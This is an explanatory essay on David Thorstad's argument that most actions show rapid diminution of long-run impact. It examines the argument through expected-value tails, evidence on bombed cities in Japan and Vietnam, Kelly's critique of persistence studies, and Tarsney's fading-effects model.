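# Rapid diminution: David Thorstad's argument that few actions have large expected effects on the far future

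## What rapid diminution claims

An action shows rapid diminution when the probability of a long-run impact falls so fast with the impact's size that the far future adds only a modest amount to the action's expected value. In *The scope of longtermism*, forthcoming in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad argues that most of the options people face show this pattern. He uses this claim, with two other considerations, to argue that longtermism holds in fewer decisions than many of its defenders suppose.

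The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain. Arguments about the far future rely heavily on this calculation because the numbers can be so large. Thorstad cites estimates of the expected number of future humanlike lives that range from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵. If 10¹³ lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them has an expected value of 10,000 lives.

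### Longtermism and its scope

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that in many decisions the best option is the one that is best for the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong form of this view for the most important decisions people face today, such as which career to choose or how to spend money when any cause is eligible. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to begin, say, 100 years from now.

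Some longtermists go further. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) describes, without endorsing, an expansive form of longtermism. On this view, effects on the far future are the main thing that makes some options better than others in nearly all decisions by nearly everyone, including what to eat for breakfast. Thorstad calls the question of how large the class of longtermist decisions is the scope question.

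Thorstad considers a thesis about which options are best, judged by their expected value at the time of choice rather than by their eventual results. The thesis leaves open what anyone has a duty to do. He splits the value of an option into a short-term part, S, and a long-term part, L, and measures each as a change (Δ) from a baseline such as doing nothing, so ΔL is the option's long-run impact. Two inequalities define the thesis, where E stands for expected value, o is the option under assessment and o′ ranges over all the available options.

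- An option is near-best for the long run if E[ΔL of o] ≥ T × the highest E[ΔL of o′]. Its expected long-run impact must reach some fixed fraction T of the best on offer. Thorstad suggests 0.9.
- An option is a swamping option if E[ΔL of o] > the highest |E[ΔS of o′]|. Its expected long-run benefit must exceed the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of every available option.

Swamping longtermism (in full, "swamping axiological strong longtermism") holds in a decision when the best option overall passes both tests. Suppose a donor can fund a clinic, worth 40 lives in the short term and 10 in the long term, or a research programme, worth 2 and 100. The research programme is best overall, near-best for the long run, and its long-term value swamps the clinic's short-term 40. If its long-term value were 45, it would still pass both tests, but the clinic would be better overall by 50 to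 47, so swamping longtermism would fail. If its long-term value were 30, neither option would pass the swamping test, so swamping longtermism would fail whichever option had the higher total.

Longtermism could also hold without swamping, if the option with the best short-term effects were also near-best for the long run. Thorstad sets that possibility aside. The leading arguments for longtermism rely on swamping, and the swamping version of longtermism is the most likely to overturn ordinary judgements about what is best. The argument that the best option is also obligatory depends on swamping too, since it usually appeals to long-run stakes large enough to override other duties.

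### The argument in four steps

Thorstad does not number his premises, but the argument runs as follows.

1. If the probability of large long-run impacts falls fast enough as those impacts grow, an option's expected long-run value is modest.
2. Most options are like this, because most actions make no large and lasting difference to the far future.
3. So most options are not swamping options.
4. So swamping longtermism fails in many decisions.

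The move from 3 to 4 holds by definition for any decision that contains no swamping option. The number of such decisions depends on how many options people have and how many they know about, which is why Thorstad brings in option unawareness.

The second step relies most on empirical evidence. Thorstad calls its supporting claim persistence skepticism, and the evidence for it comes mostly from economists who have looked for lasting effects of wartime bombing and other historical shocks. One objection is that even a trivial act, such as holding up traffic for a minute, can alter which children people conceive, and so who lives in every later generation. Thorstad accepts that mundane acts may change the identities of future people very widely, but answers that this need not change how good the future is, since an act can replace one set of people with another without making better or worse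 futures any more likely.

### How fast is fast enough

Thorstad's argument starts with a mathematical claim, which he states loosely. He says that expected long-run value may be astronomical if probabilities fall more slowly than impacts grow, and quite modest if they fall quickly. The exact version uses a curve whose height at each point x is the probability that the option's long-run benefit exceeds x lives. The expected benefit is the area under that curve. For whole lives, this is the chance of saving at least one, plus the chance of saving at least two, and so on. If benefits have no upper limit, the area is finite only if, roughly speaking, the curve falls faster than 1/x. A curve that falls exactly as 1/x adds the same area between 100 and 1,000 lives as between 10 and 100, and the same again for every further factor of ten, so its total area is infinite.

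Thorstad illustrates rapid diminution with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The probability of a long-run impact above fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomical impacts contribute practically nothing to the expected value. This is correct, but the example also involves cancellation, which Thorstad treats as a separate consideration. A bell curve centred at zero has an expected value of zero whatever its tails look like, because every possible benefit is offset by an equally likely harm of the same size. To isolate diminution, we can consider only the benefits, which are worth about four lives in expectation. Outcomes above fifty lives contribute less than a ten-thousandth of a life to that figure.

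Thorstad gives a cleaner example in his talk *The scope of longtermism* at the Global Priorities Institute. An option saves ten lives on average, with a standard deviation of twenty. Ten standard deviations above the average is 210 lives, far below eight billion, and outcomes beyond that point contribute almost nothing to the expected value. He describes rapid diminution in the talk as "thin tails".

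The bell curve has some of the thinnest tails of any commonly used distribution. Power laws, which statisticians often fit to large fortunes and city sizes, have much thicker tails. Suppose an option is certain to bring a long-run benefit of at least 10 lives, and the chance of exceeding x lives falls as (10/x) raised to some exponent. Because the future holds only so many lives, any benefit above a cap is counted as equal to the cap. The two caps below are the ends of the range of estimates that Thorstad cites.

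| Exponent | Chance of more than 8 billion lives | Expected lives, cap at 10¹³ | Expected lives, cap at 10⁵⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1.6 in 10¹⁸ | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | about 1.3 in a billion | about 286 | about 1,250 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 28,000 | about 20 million | about 2 × 10²⁸ |

Large impacts are less likely than small ones in all three rows. The size of the future is irrelevant to the expected effect only in the top row, and it determines nearly all of the expected effect in the bottom row.

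Whether any of these figures is modest depends on the short-term alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so an option that costs $10 million has to save more than about 2,500 lives in expectation to beat them. With the cap at 10¹³, the expected benefit is far below that threshold for exponents of 2 and 1, but thousands of times above it for an exponent of 0.5. The option beats bednets only if the exponent is below about 0.87. It is hard to imagine having data on long-run effects good enough to reliably distinguish 0.87 from 1.

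The height of the curve matters too. Suppose an option has only a one-in-a-million chance of any lasting effect, and that if it has one, the benefit follows the law with exponent 0.5. With the cap at 10¹³, its expected long-run benefit drops from 20 million lives to 20. Persistence skepticism, the view that most actions have no large and lasting effect, bears most directly on height. It is less informative about how the exceptions divide between large and astronomical effects. If the future could hold 10⁵⁵ lives, the same option has an expected benefit of 2 × 10²² lives, so a low curve supports Thorstad's conclusion only if the future is not too big. Thorstad suggests that skepticism about the size and value of the future could supplement his argument.

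So the shape of the tail needs a separate argument, and the bell curve does not provide one. Thorstad concedes part of this in a footnote, where he denies that a normal distribution is always the right model of far-future impacts, but he does not say which model is right for which options.

### Size and time

Thorstad defines rapid diminution over the size of impacts, not over time. Each possible value of the total long-run impact has a probability, and the definition concerns how these probabilities fall as the impact gets larger.

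Other writers describe something slightly different. Riley Harris, in *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, written for the Global Priorities Institute, describes an action's effects as spreading over time, and compares how fast the probability of the intended effects falls with how fast their scale grows. The economist Philip Trammell, in a 2025 comment on the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, paraphrases rapid diminution as the claim that an action's positive impact per unit of time quickly falls to zero.

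Duration connects the two readings. Suppose an action does good equivalent to ten lives each year for as long as its effect lasts. Its total impact exceeds 10,000 lives only if the effect lasts more than a thousand years, so the tail of the impact distribution is the tail of the distribution of durations. If the effect has the same chance of ending every year, with a half-life of 30 years, it has about one chance in a thousand of lasting 300 years and about one in 10³⁰ of lasting 3,000. The tail is therefore very thin, and the expected total is about 430 lives.

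But effects might become more secure as they age, as an institution or a religion might. If an effect always has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, its probability of surviving x years falls as 1/x, the borderline case. So fading over time gives thin tails only if it is fast enough and does not slow down too much.

The readings can also give different results for the same action. A tiny chance of preventing human extinction may have a small expected value even though the effect would not fade if it occurred. Conversely, an effect can become steadily less likely to last while the civilisation it touches grows, so that the good at stake each year rises faster than the chance of still making a difference falls. This is the race in Harris's summary, and its outcome depends on the rates of fading and growth, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled explicitly.

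### Washing out

Thorstad says that rapid diminution is not enough by itself, because some actions have a real chance of changing the far future by much more than they change the present. His example in the talk is the Roman sack of Carthage, which he thinks even people at the time could expect to matter greatly for a very long time. Persistence skepticism does not help in that case. He instead doubts that anyone could have said then, or could say now, whether the long-run effect was good or bad.

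Thorstad calls this second consideration washing out, meaning that possible long-run benefits and harms largely cancel in expected value. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or, equally, into that founder's chief opponent.

One of Thorstad's reasons to expect cancellation starts from the common Bayesian idea that someone who knows nothing about an option's long-run value should treat gains and losses of any given size as equally likely. Evidence about the far future is usually weak, so it should shift that view only slightly. His other reason is that people forecast long-run value badly. Studies of forecasts over 20 to 30 years show mixed accuracy, and he knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields. Many economists and risk analysts decline to make such forecasts. Value also depends on many things, including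 population, health, education and social inclusion, so it is harder to predict than the number of malaria deaths a programme will prevent.

Thorstad makes this precise with a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. The model starts with a bell curve around zero for the value of an action, and a forecast is the true value plus random error. The rational estimate is then the forecast multiplied by D, where D = 1/(1 + the variance of the error ÷ the variance of the starting curve). If the starting curve has a standard deviation of 10 lives and the error one of 100, D is about 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives shrinks to about 10. This result again depends heavily on the bell curve. If the starting curve were instead a symmetric one with power-law tails, and the error stayed the same, a forecast of 1,000 lives would barely shrink, because a real effect of that size would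 no longer be so much less likely than a huge error.

In the talk, Thorstad says that neither diminution nor cancellation is enough alone to make expected effects on the far future small, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose an action is certain to either help or harm 10¹³ future lives, with a 51% chance of helping. The possible benefits and harms nearly cancel, but the remaining 2% is still worth 200 billion lives. With numbers that large, cancellation would have to be almost perfect to make the expected effect small, and Thorstad claims only that it is significant. If diminution has already reduced the likely impacts to hundreds or thousands of lives, rough cancellation is enough.

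A reader can still accept washing out and reject rapid diminution. Thorstad mentions the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's suggestion that even the most mundane actions may have extreme consequences. In that case the tails would be thick, but the expected value could still be small because nobody can tell whether the consequences will be good or bad. Thorstad does not hold this view, though he notes that it too would narrow the scope of swamping longtermism.

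The phrase "washing out" has a second use, which can cause confusion. Greaves and MacAskill's "washing-out hypothesis" is the claim that expected differences in value between actions decay with time, fast enough for near-future effects to dominate. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum often use the phrase in this sense, which is closer to what Harris and Trammell describe as rapid diminution than to Thorstad's cancellation of benefits against harms. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions, but not of a society deciding how to spend its resources.

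### From "many options" to "most options"

Thorstad's claims have grown stronger over time. In the talk he defended a "rarity thesis", that the vast majority of options are not swamping options, but he readily granted that longtermism probably holds for a present-day philanthropist who is free to support any cause. The Global Priorities Institute then issued a working paper, Thorstad (2021), *The scope of longtermism*. Its cover is dated June 2021, but the text cites works from 2022, so it must be a later revision. In it he claimed that "many options" show rapid diminution, and that "many of our actions" have no large persisting impact. In the accepted version, "most" replaces "many" in both phrases.

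The change strengthens the working paper's "many", which was too weak to support step 3. Even if many options fail to swamp, many others might succeed, and a single swamping option can be enough to make swamping longtermism true of a decision.

Thorstad also added the footnote about the normal distribution and the diagrams of rapid diminution and washing out. In the working paper, swamping longtermism was a thesis about "a wide class of decision situations". It is now a condition that each decision meets or fails, which makes it easier to ask how many decisions meet it. The main case study used to be preventing childhood blindness, where few people would expect effects on the far future to dominate. It is now reducing existential risk, the cause longtermists care about most.

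Thorstad also now reads the historical evidence more negatively. In the working paper he concluded that research on persistence "may not provide strong support" for the hope that lasting effects could swamp short-term ones. He now writes that lasting effects much larger than an action's short-term effects are possible but "usually highly unlikely", and he cites three further works for the claim that the findings are largely negative.

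## Historical evidence on whether large effects last

If persistence skepticism is right and most actions make no large and lasting difference, economists who look for lasting effects of past events should rarely find large ones. Thorstad checks this against persistence studies, the field of economics that tests whether historical events still have measurable effects decades or centuries later. His main examples are wartime bombing campaigns, which did so much damage that most people would expect it to last.

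### Bombed cities in Japan

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein studied how 303 Japanese cities grew after the Second World War. They measured each city's share of the national population in 1940, 1947 and 1960. The cities that lost the most in the war should have caught up afterwards if the damage was temporary, and grown no faster than the others if it was permanent. Cities also grew or shrank during the war for other reasons, so Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the effect of the bombs.

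They estimate that the typical city had regained all of its lost share by 1960. After adjusting for differences in cities' growth before the war, they estimate that the recovery was 76% complete by 1960 and 103% by 1965. The 1965 estimate has a standard error of 16 points, so the data are consistent with almost 30% of the loss remaining.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly. The return of residents who had fled can't fully explain this, because the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that Hiroshima's internal layout also recovered within five years, although the bomb had destroyed the centre and spared the outskirts. In later work on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city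 typically recovered even the specific industries it had before.

Government money explains little of this. In the worst-hit cities, reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of growth that ranged from 55% to 96%. Davis and Weinstein think people came back mainly because the places kept their advantages, such as a river, a coast or a plain. Their longer data series fits this explanation. The regions of Japan that were crowded in 725 were mostly still crowded in 1998, with a rank correlation of 0.71. So the paper also documents a pattern that lasted more than a millennium, and the bombs did not change whatever caused it.

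The study compares cities with each other, so it would miss any damage the war did to all of them equally. It measures population, not income or health. Davis and Weinstein also concede that a small permanent effect could go unnoticed beside a large temporary one.

Thorstad's most striking example is that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. In the forum thread that Mathers started in 2025, Trammell objects that this does not show a full recovery. The cities would have kept growing without the bombs, so they may now be permanently about ten years behind where they would have been. In that case, most of the effect of the bombing could still be in the future.

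This is a good objection to the fact that Thorstad cites, but Davis and Weinstein's test is more demanding. In a growing country, a city that stays ten years behind has a smaller share of the population than it would have had, and they found no such gap, on average, by 1965. Their results don't rule out a lag of a few years, which would be within the margin of error, or a lag that affected the whole country. How much a permanent lag matters for the far future also depends on how the city's population grows. If it eventually levels off, a city that is ten years behind reaches the same level ten years later, and the total loss stops growing.

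### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, studied a poorer and more rural country and had data on living standards as well as population. American aircraft dropped at least three times as much ordnance by weight in Indochina as in all of the Second World War. In Vietnam, about 70% of it fell on a tenth of the 584 districts in their sample.

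A simple comparison of these districts would mislead because American planners did not choose targets at random. For example, they mostly avoided the poor north-west, which was close to China. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South that Cold War negotiators drew in 1954. Districts near the line suffered more bombing for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects.

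Miguel and Roland estimate that an average amount of bombing raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 to a rise of 3.5. The national rate was 41%. They also found no robust harm to consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density through 2002. Heavily bombed areas had somewhat lower consumption in the early 1990s, but consumption then grew faster there. Extra state investment in those areas in the 1980s probably helped. In 2023 Miguel and Roland issued a correction because they had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, but the estimates changed only modestly.

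The range for poverty looks narrow because it is for a district with average bombing. The estimate is proportional to the amount of bombing. A few districts received ten times the average, and for them the range runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 35. Miguel and Roland also left out the most heavily bombed district, Quang Tri, as an outlier. They report some signs that extremely intense bombing had lasting effects, though they call this speculative.

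Miguel and Roland also could not observe a Vietnam without the war. In 2005 income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, and nobody knows how much of that gap the war explains. Miguel and Roland reply that Vietnam's economy grew by about 6% a year from 1993 to 2003, so the war did not trap the whole country in poverty. But Trammell's point applies here too, since a country can grow quickly and still be much poorer than it would have been without a war.

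A newer study, Le Thy Ha's *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (2026), finds more lasting damage by comparing villages in the former South. American planners rounded villages' security scores, so two nearly identical villages could fall on either side of a threshold, and the one just below it was bombed more heavily. In 2018, people in bombed villages had incomes more than 50% lower than they would otherwise have had, and the share in low-skilled work was about 10 percentage points higher. This was true even of people born after the war. Le Thy Ha argues that district averages hide these differences between villages.

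Bombing had no detectable effect on the villages' populations or education levels in 2018. A study that measured only population, as Davis and Weinstein's did, would not have detected the damage. But Le Thy Ha estimates that the effects on occupations take 1.3 to 1.6 generations to disappear. If a generation is 30 years, that is about 40 to 50 years, which is long by the standards of economics, but Greaves and MacAskill's far future begins only after a century.

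Results from other countries vary. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, West German cities recovered much as Japanese cities did, but East German cities did not. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) attributes part of Laos's slow growth to the legacy of American bombing.

Thorstad writes that the differences between more and less bombed areas had vanished "a half-century later". The city populations in Davis and Weinstein's 2002 paper end in 1965 and Miguel and Roland's data end in 2002, so the intervals after the bombing are 20 and 27 years. This does not weaken his argument much, because damage that has disappeared after 27 years is unlikely to reappear after 100.

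### Effects that seem to have lasted

Thorstad also discusses several findings that suggest large effects can last. The economist Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents about the origins of enslaved people to estimate how many people each African country lost to the slave trades between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most relative to their size were, on average, the poorest in 2000. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon later found that people from the ethnic groups that slave traders raided most heavily are less trusting today.

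Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn linked ploughing to gender roles. Where people's ancestors farmed with the plough, which takes more upper-body strength than the hoe, fewer women now work outside the home. The same pattern appears among the children of immigrants to the United States, who live in the same country but differ in ancestry. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues argue that the medieval Catholic Church made Europeans more individualistic by banning cousin marriage, which weakened family ties.

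Thorstad has three reservations about these findings.

Thorstad notes that studies finding long-lasting historical effects are disputed. He cites a 2021 review by Jaime Sevilla and the work of the economist Morgan Kelly, whose statistical criticism applies to most of the field.

Thorstad also says that such findings are "few and far between". That is hard to reconcile with the literature, since Kelly and a co-author could examine 30 of them from leading journals alone. The findings are few only if the criticism invalidates most of them. Nobody knows how many researchers looked for a lasting effect, found nothing and never published. Of the three works that Thorstad cites for largely negative results, one is David Albouy's comment on a single famous paper about colonial institutions, and another is about how to calculate standard errors. These works give reasons to doubt positive results but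 don't show how many studies found negative ones.

His third reservation is that these events may not be cases of swamping, because they also had enormous effects at the time. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, and the plough made farming much more productive. But none of these studies compares the total short-run effects with the total long-run effects. If an event does some harm at the time and then a hundredth as much every year, the later harm is larger after a century. The plough's benefits to farming also recurred every year, so most of them were not short-run effects.

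### Kelly's statistical criticism

A typical persistence study tests whether something about the past of a set of places predicts something about their present. Researchers judge the result by its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. If the places are independent, chance alone produces a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 only about one time in twenty. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5.

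But neighbouring places resemble each other, so they are not independent. If ten neighbouring districts are all rich for the same reason, they are closer to one observation than to ten. A formula that treats them as ten independent observations gives a standard error that is too small, and therefore a t-statistic that is too large.

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, compares such data to a landscape. Height could stand for income on one map and for medieval heresy trials on another. When neighbouring places have similar values, each map has a few broad hills instead of many small bumps. If we lay one map over the other, the hills will often line up with hills or with valleys, even when the two variables are unrelated.

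Kelly simulated pairs of unrelated random maps at 200 points scattered over a square. When the resemblance between neighbouring points died out over a tenth of the square's width, about 20% of the pairs gave a t-statistic above 2. When it died out over three-tenths, nearly half did, and a t-statistic had to reach 5.5 to be as unlikely as one of 2 is supposed to be. When the points were the locations of historical African ethnic groups and the resemblance died out over about the width of Nigeria, a quarter of the unrelated pairs gave t-statistics above 4.7.

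Kelly then took 27 published studies, replaced the historical variable in many of them with random maps, and checked how often these predicted the present better than the real history did. Only about a quarter of the results were robust. A 2020 version, *Understanding Persistence*, checked for broad geographical trends, such as northern Italy being richer than the south. Across 25 studies, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half, so the problem affects the estimates as well as their standard errors.

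The 2019 test had two weaknesses. Kelly usually took the first regression in each paper, before the original researchers had added all their controls, and chose the random maps by rough plausibility. Conley and Kelly (2024) improved on both points in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, published in the Journal of International Economics in 2025. They used regressions with full controls and fitted the random maps to each study's own data. The table gives their results for the findings Thorstad mentions, along with Kelly's earlier results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

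| Finding | Original p-value | p-value against random maps, with simple trends | How often random maps did better in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade and income | 0.003 | 0.031 | 1% |
| Slave trade and trust | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 7% |
| Plough and gender roles | below 0.001 | 0.085 | 10% |
| Kinship (Schulz) | below 0.001 | 0.062 | not tested |

The two results on the slave trade hold up reasonably well here, but the other two are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence on immigrants' children does not fully remove the doubt about the plough result, because their parents' home countries still neighbour each other.

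Conley and Kelly then applied a stricter method, which allows more flexible trends and treats the data as a few large blocks, usually four. Of the 30 studies they examined, only 2 remained significant at the 5% level and 2 more at the 10% level.

A defender of the field can reply that this test is very demanding. With four blocks, an estimate must be about three standard errors from zero to count as significant, so the test will miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly acknowledge that an insignificant result does not mean there is no effect, and say they are not trying to disprove any individual study. They write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether history's legacies are overwhelming or trivial.

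Kelly's criticism therefore gives Thorstad only limited support. It removes much of the evidence that effects last without showing that they fade. It can also weaken findings of no effect, because similarity between neighbouring places widens the true margin of error around zero. Miguel and Roland allowed for this similarity, and their results barely changed.

### From striking events to rare ones

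The bombing results suggest that many ordinary actions, such as a donation or a career choice, are very unlikely to leave a lasting mark on the world if even an atomic bomb leaves none on a city. But the size of an event is a poor guide to how long its effects last. People have strong reasons to rebuild the buildings that bombs destroy. A law, a religion or a border may have a smaller effect at first but last longer, because people have reasons to maintain it.

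The studies also measure only part of what matters. Thorstad notes that the atomic bombings ended a major war, so he does not claim that they had no significant long-term effects. If the bombings changed how later governments thought about nuclear weapons, no comparison between Hiroshima and other Japanese cities would show it. Thorstad accepts that persistence studies may miss some lasting effects, and invites critics to offer other evidence.

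Samples of this size also provide very little evidence about rare events. Suppose researchers check n independent events and find that none had a lasting effect. If each event had a probability p of having one, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. Finding none among 300 events is therefore still consistent with a frequency of about 1%.

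Davis and Weinstein's 303 cities do not support even that bound, because they all went through the same war and national recovery. Davis and Weinstein also estimated an average, which could suggest a full recovery even if one or two cities never recovered.

A frequency of 1% is still very large for longtermist arguments, in which even a one-in-a-billion chance can be worth thousands of lives. To rule out a one-in-a-billion frequency by the same method, researchers would need about three billion independent events, none of which had a lasting effect.

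Thorstad can plausibly reply that economists choose dramatic events to study, so the frequency among everyday actions should be much lower. But the studies don't show how much lower, and this could matter a great deal. In terms of the power-law example, the historical record is good evidence that the curve is low, but it provides almost no information about its tail.

The evidence supports Thorstad fairly well for typical actions. Local gains and losses in population and wealth tend to fade within decades, and even the more pessimistic results from Vietnam suggest that effects end within about two generations. We can therefore reasonably expect most actions to have no large, predictable effect on the far future.

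The historical record provides almost no evidence about rare actions with a small chance of an enormous and lasting effect. People who disagree about whether a particular action is one of these have to explain what would sustain or end its effect.

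## Tarsney's model of how fast effects fade

Whether a lasting effect outweighs short-term good depends on how much good it does each year and how likely something is to end it. Tarsney assigns numbers to both in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*. He compares two ways to spend $1 million: public health programmes in poor countries, and work to reduce the risk of human extinction, such as research on new pathogens. He then asks how quickly the second option's effect can fade before the first option becomes better. Where the facts are uncertain, he mostly chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

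### What a lasting difference requires

Tarsney considers projects that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their long-run value depends on four factors.

- Importance: how much better the target state is than the alternative at any given time.
- Tractability: how much the project raises the probability of reaching the target state.
- Persistence: how long the target state tends to last.
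- Persistence of the alternative: how long the world would otherwise have stayed out of the target state.

The last factor is easy to overlook. If a campaign wins people the vote ten years before they would have won it anyway, its effect on voting rights lasts ten years, even if the right itself lasts forever.

Tarsney combines the last two factors using nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the project succeeded. If a project saves humanity from a pandemic, a later war that kills everyone would nullify the project's effect, as would the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place. If the expected number of such events per year, r, is constant, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

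In the 2019 working-paper version, Tarsney describes the same process as influence that "fades out". An action may make a good state much more likely 100 years from now, but barely more likely a million years from now.

### Power and knowledge

Tarsney distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to improve the far future. They might lack the power, so that no available action would help much even if they knew the exact chances of every outcome, or they might lack the knowledge to tell which actions would help. He finds the second explanation much more plausible, because an ordinary person who knew all the chances could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince the people in charge.

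His model does not separate the two explanations, because an action's expected value is the same whichever is true.

Rapid diminution is partly a claim about how much our actions can change the far future. Thorstad argues against longtermism as a claim about expected value, but he says in a footnote that rapid diminution also limits longtermism as a claim about the results that options actually produce. This fits his evidence, because if a bombed city really does recover, better knowledge would not have revealed a permanent loss of population. He does not say the same of washing out, which is about what we can know of our effects on the far future.

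Thorstad and Tarsney can both be right, because most actions may have no lasting effect even though a perfectly informed person could find a few that would.

Tarsney also uses "persistence skepticism" a little differently from Thorstad. For Tarsney, it is the view that longtermist projects do less good than their supporters expect mainly because their effects fade. A persistence skeptic in this sense can accept that trivial differences last. For example, a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years.

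### If humanity stays on Earth

Tarsney's simpler model assumes that humanity never settles other star systems:

EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, and v is the value per year of humanity's existence after that. The integral runs from the start of Tarsney's far future, a thousand years from now, until Earth becomes uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average time until the first nullifying event. The expected value is therefore about pv/r.

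Tarsney measures value in units of 10,000 healthy life-years, which is roughly what $1 million buys in public health. At $3,000 per life, the money saves about 333 people, and he counts 30 healthy years for each. He assumes humanity will keep producing about six billion healthy life-years each year, so v is 600,000 units.

To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity's labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. That labour comes to about 10¹⁶ hours, and $1 million pays for 20,000 of them, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

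Multiplying p by v gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units a year. To be worth more than one unit, and so beat public health, the effect has to last more than about 83 million years on average, which means r must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since the annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may be higher than that. Even if r were zero, the project would be worth only six units, because he assumes that Earth stays habitable for 500 million years.

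But the threshold also depends on p and v, and Tarsney thinks his value for p is far too low. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and humanity produced 100 times as much value each year, the long-run project would be better whenever r was below 0.006, which is about one nullifying event every 170 years. So someone who expects effects to fade fairly quickly can still favour the long-run project if they think $1 million can reduce the risk by enough.

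### If humanity settles other stars

In Tarsney's second model, the value at stake grows as people settle more star systems:

EV = p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

The new terms are w, the value per settled star per year, and n(t), the number of stars people have reached by time t. Tarsney assumes 300 million people per star, so w is 30,000 units. Settlement spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The radius of the settled region grows in proportion to time, so its volume grows with the cube of time, and so, roughly, does the number of stars in it.

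Tarsney's figures put n(t) at about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ within the Milky Way. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so the expected value is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴ if we ignore Earth's small contribution. This exceeds one unit when r is below about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. That threshold is more than 10,000 times as high as the one for an Earth-bound humanity.

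Because of the fourth power, dividing r by ten also multiplies the value by 10,000. This pattern does not hold for a while after settlers have filled the Milky Way, which takes 1.3 million years, because stars are much scarcer beyond it. The table gives some of Tarsney's results.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Units if humanity stays on Earth | Units with settlement | Time for 99% of the settlement value to accrue |
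|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 449 billion | 1 billion years |

A later passage in the paper gives 4.39 × 10¹² units for settlement at r = 10⁻⁸, which is about ten times too high.

These results show that thin tails don't always keep expected value modest. When r is fixed, the probability that an effect lasts t years falls exponentially. But with settlement, the total benefit grows roughly with the fourth power of its duration, so an effect that lasts twice as long does about 16 times as much good. The probability of a benefit still eventually falls faster than any power law as the benefit grows, so the expected value is finite, but it can be enormous.

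Preventing extinction is also an unusually favourable case. Tarsney expects a higher r for attempts to reform institutions or change values, because later generations can undo the change, or make it themselves if the attempt fails. The historical studies suggest that many economic effects fade within decades. An effect with a constant half-life of 30 years has about one chance in 10 billion of lasting until Tarsney's far future begins. His model therefore gives considerable support to Thorstad's argument about ordinary actions, provided we can be confident about r.

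### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows what r is for human civilisation. Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 10⁻² per year, but sees no clear reason to rule out even 10⁻²⁰. To find the expected value, we must calculate the value at each possible rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates first gives a very different answer.

Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that r is 10⁻³ and assigns the remaining 0.1% probability to 10⁻⁶. The average rate hardly changes, but the expected duration doubles, from 1,000 years to about 2,000. If humanity stays on Earth, the project's value also doubles, to a still negligible 0.000024 units, but if settlement is certain, the value rises from 0.00034 units to about 47,000.

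Tarsney makes a similar calculation without assuming that settlement is certain. He argues that it would be overconfident to assign a probability below one in a thousand to settlement, or to r being at most 10⁻⁶ if settlement occurs. Together these give a one-in-a-million probability of settlement with r that low. That alone makes the project worth about 47 units.

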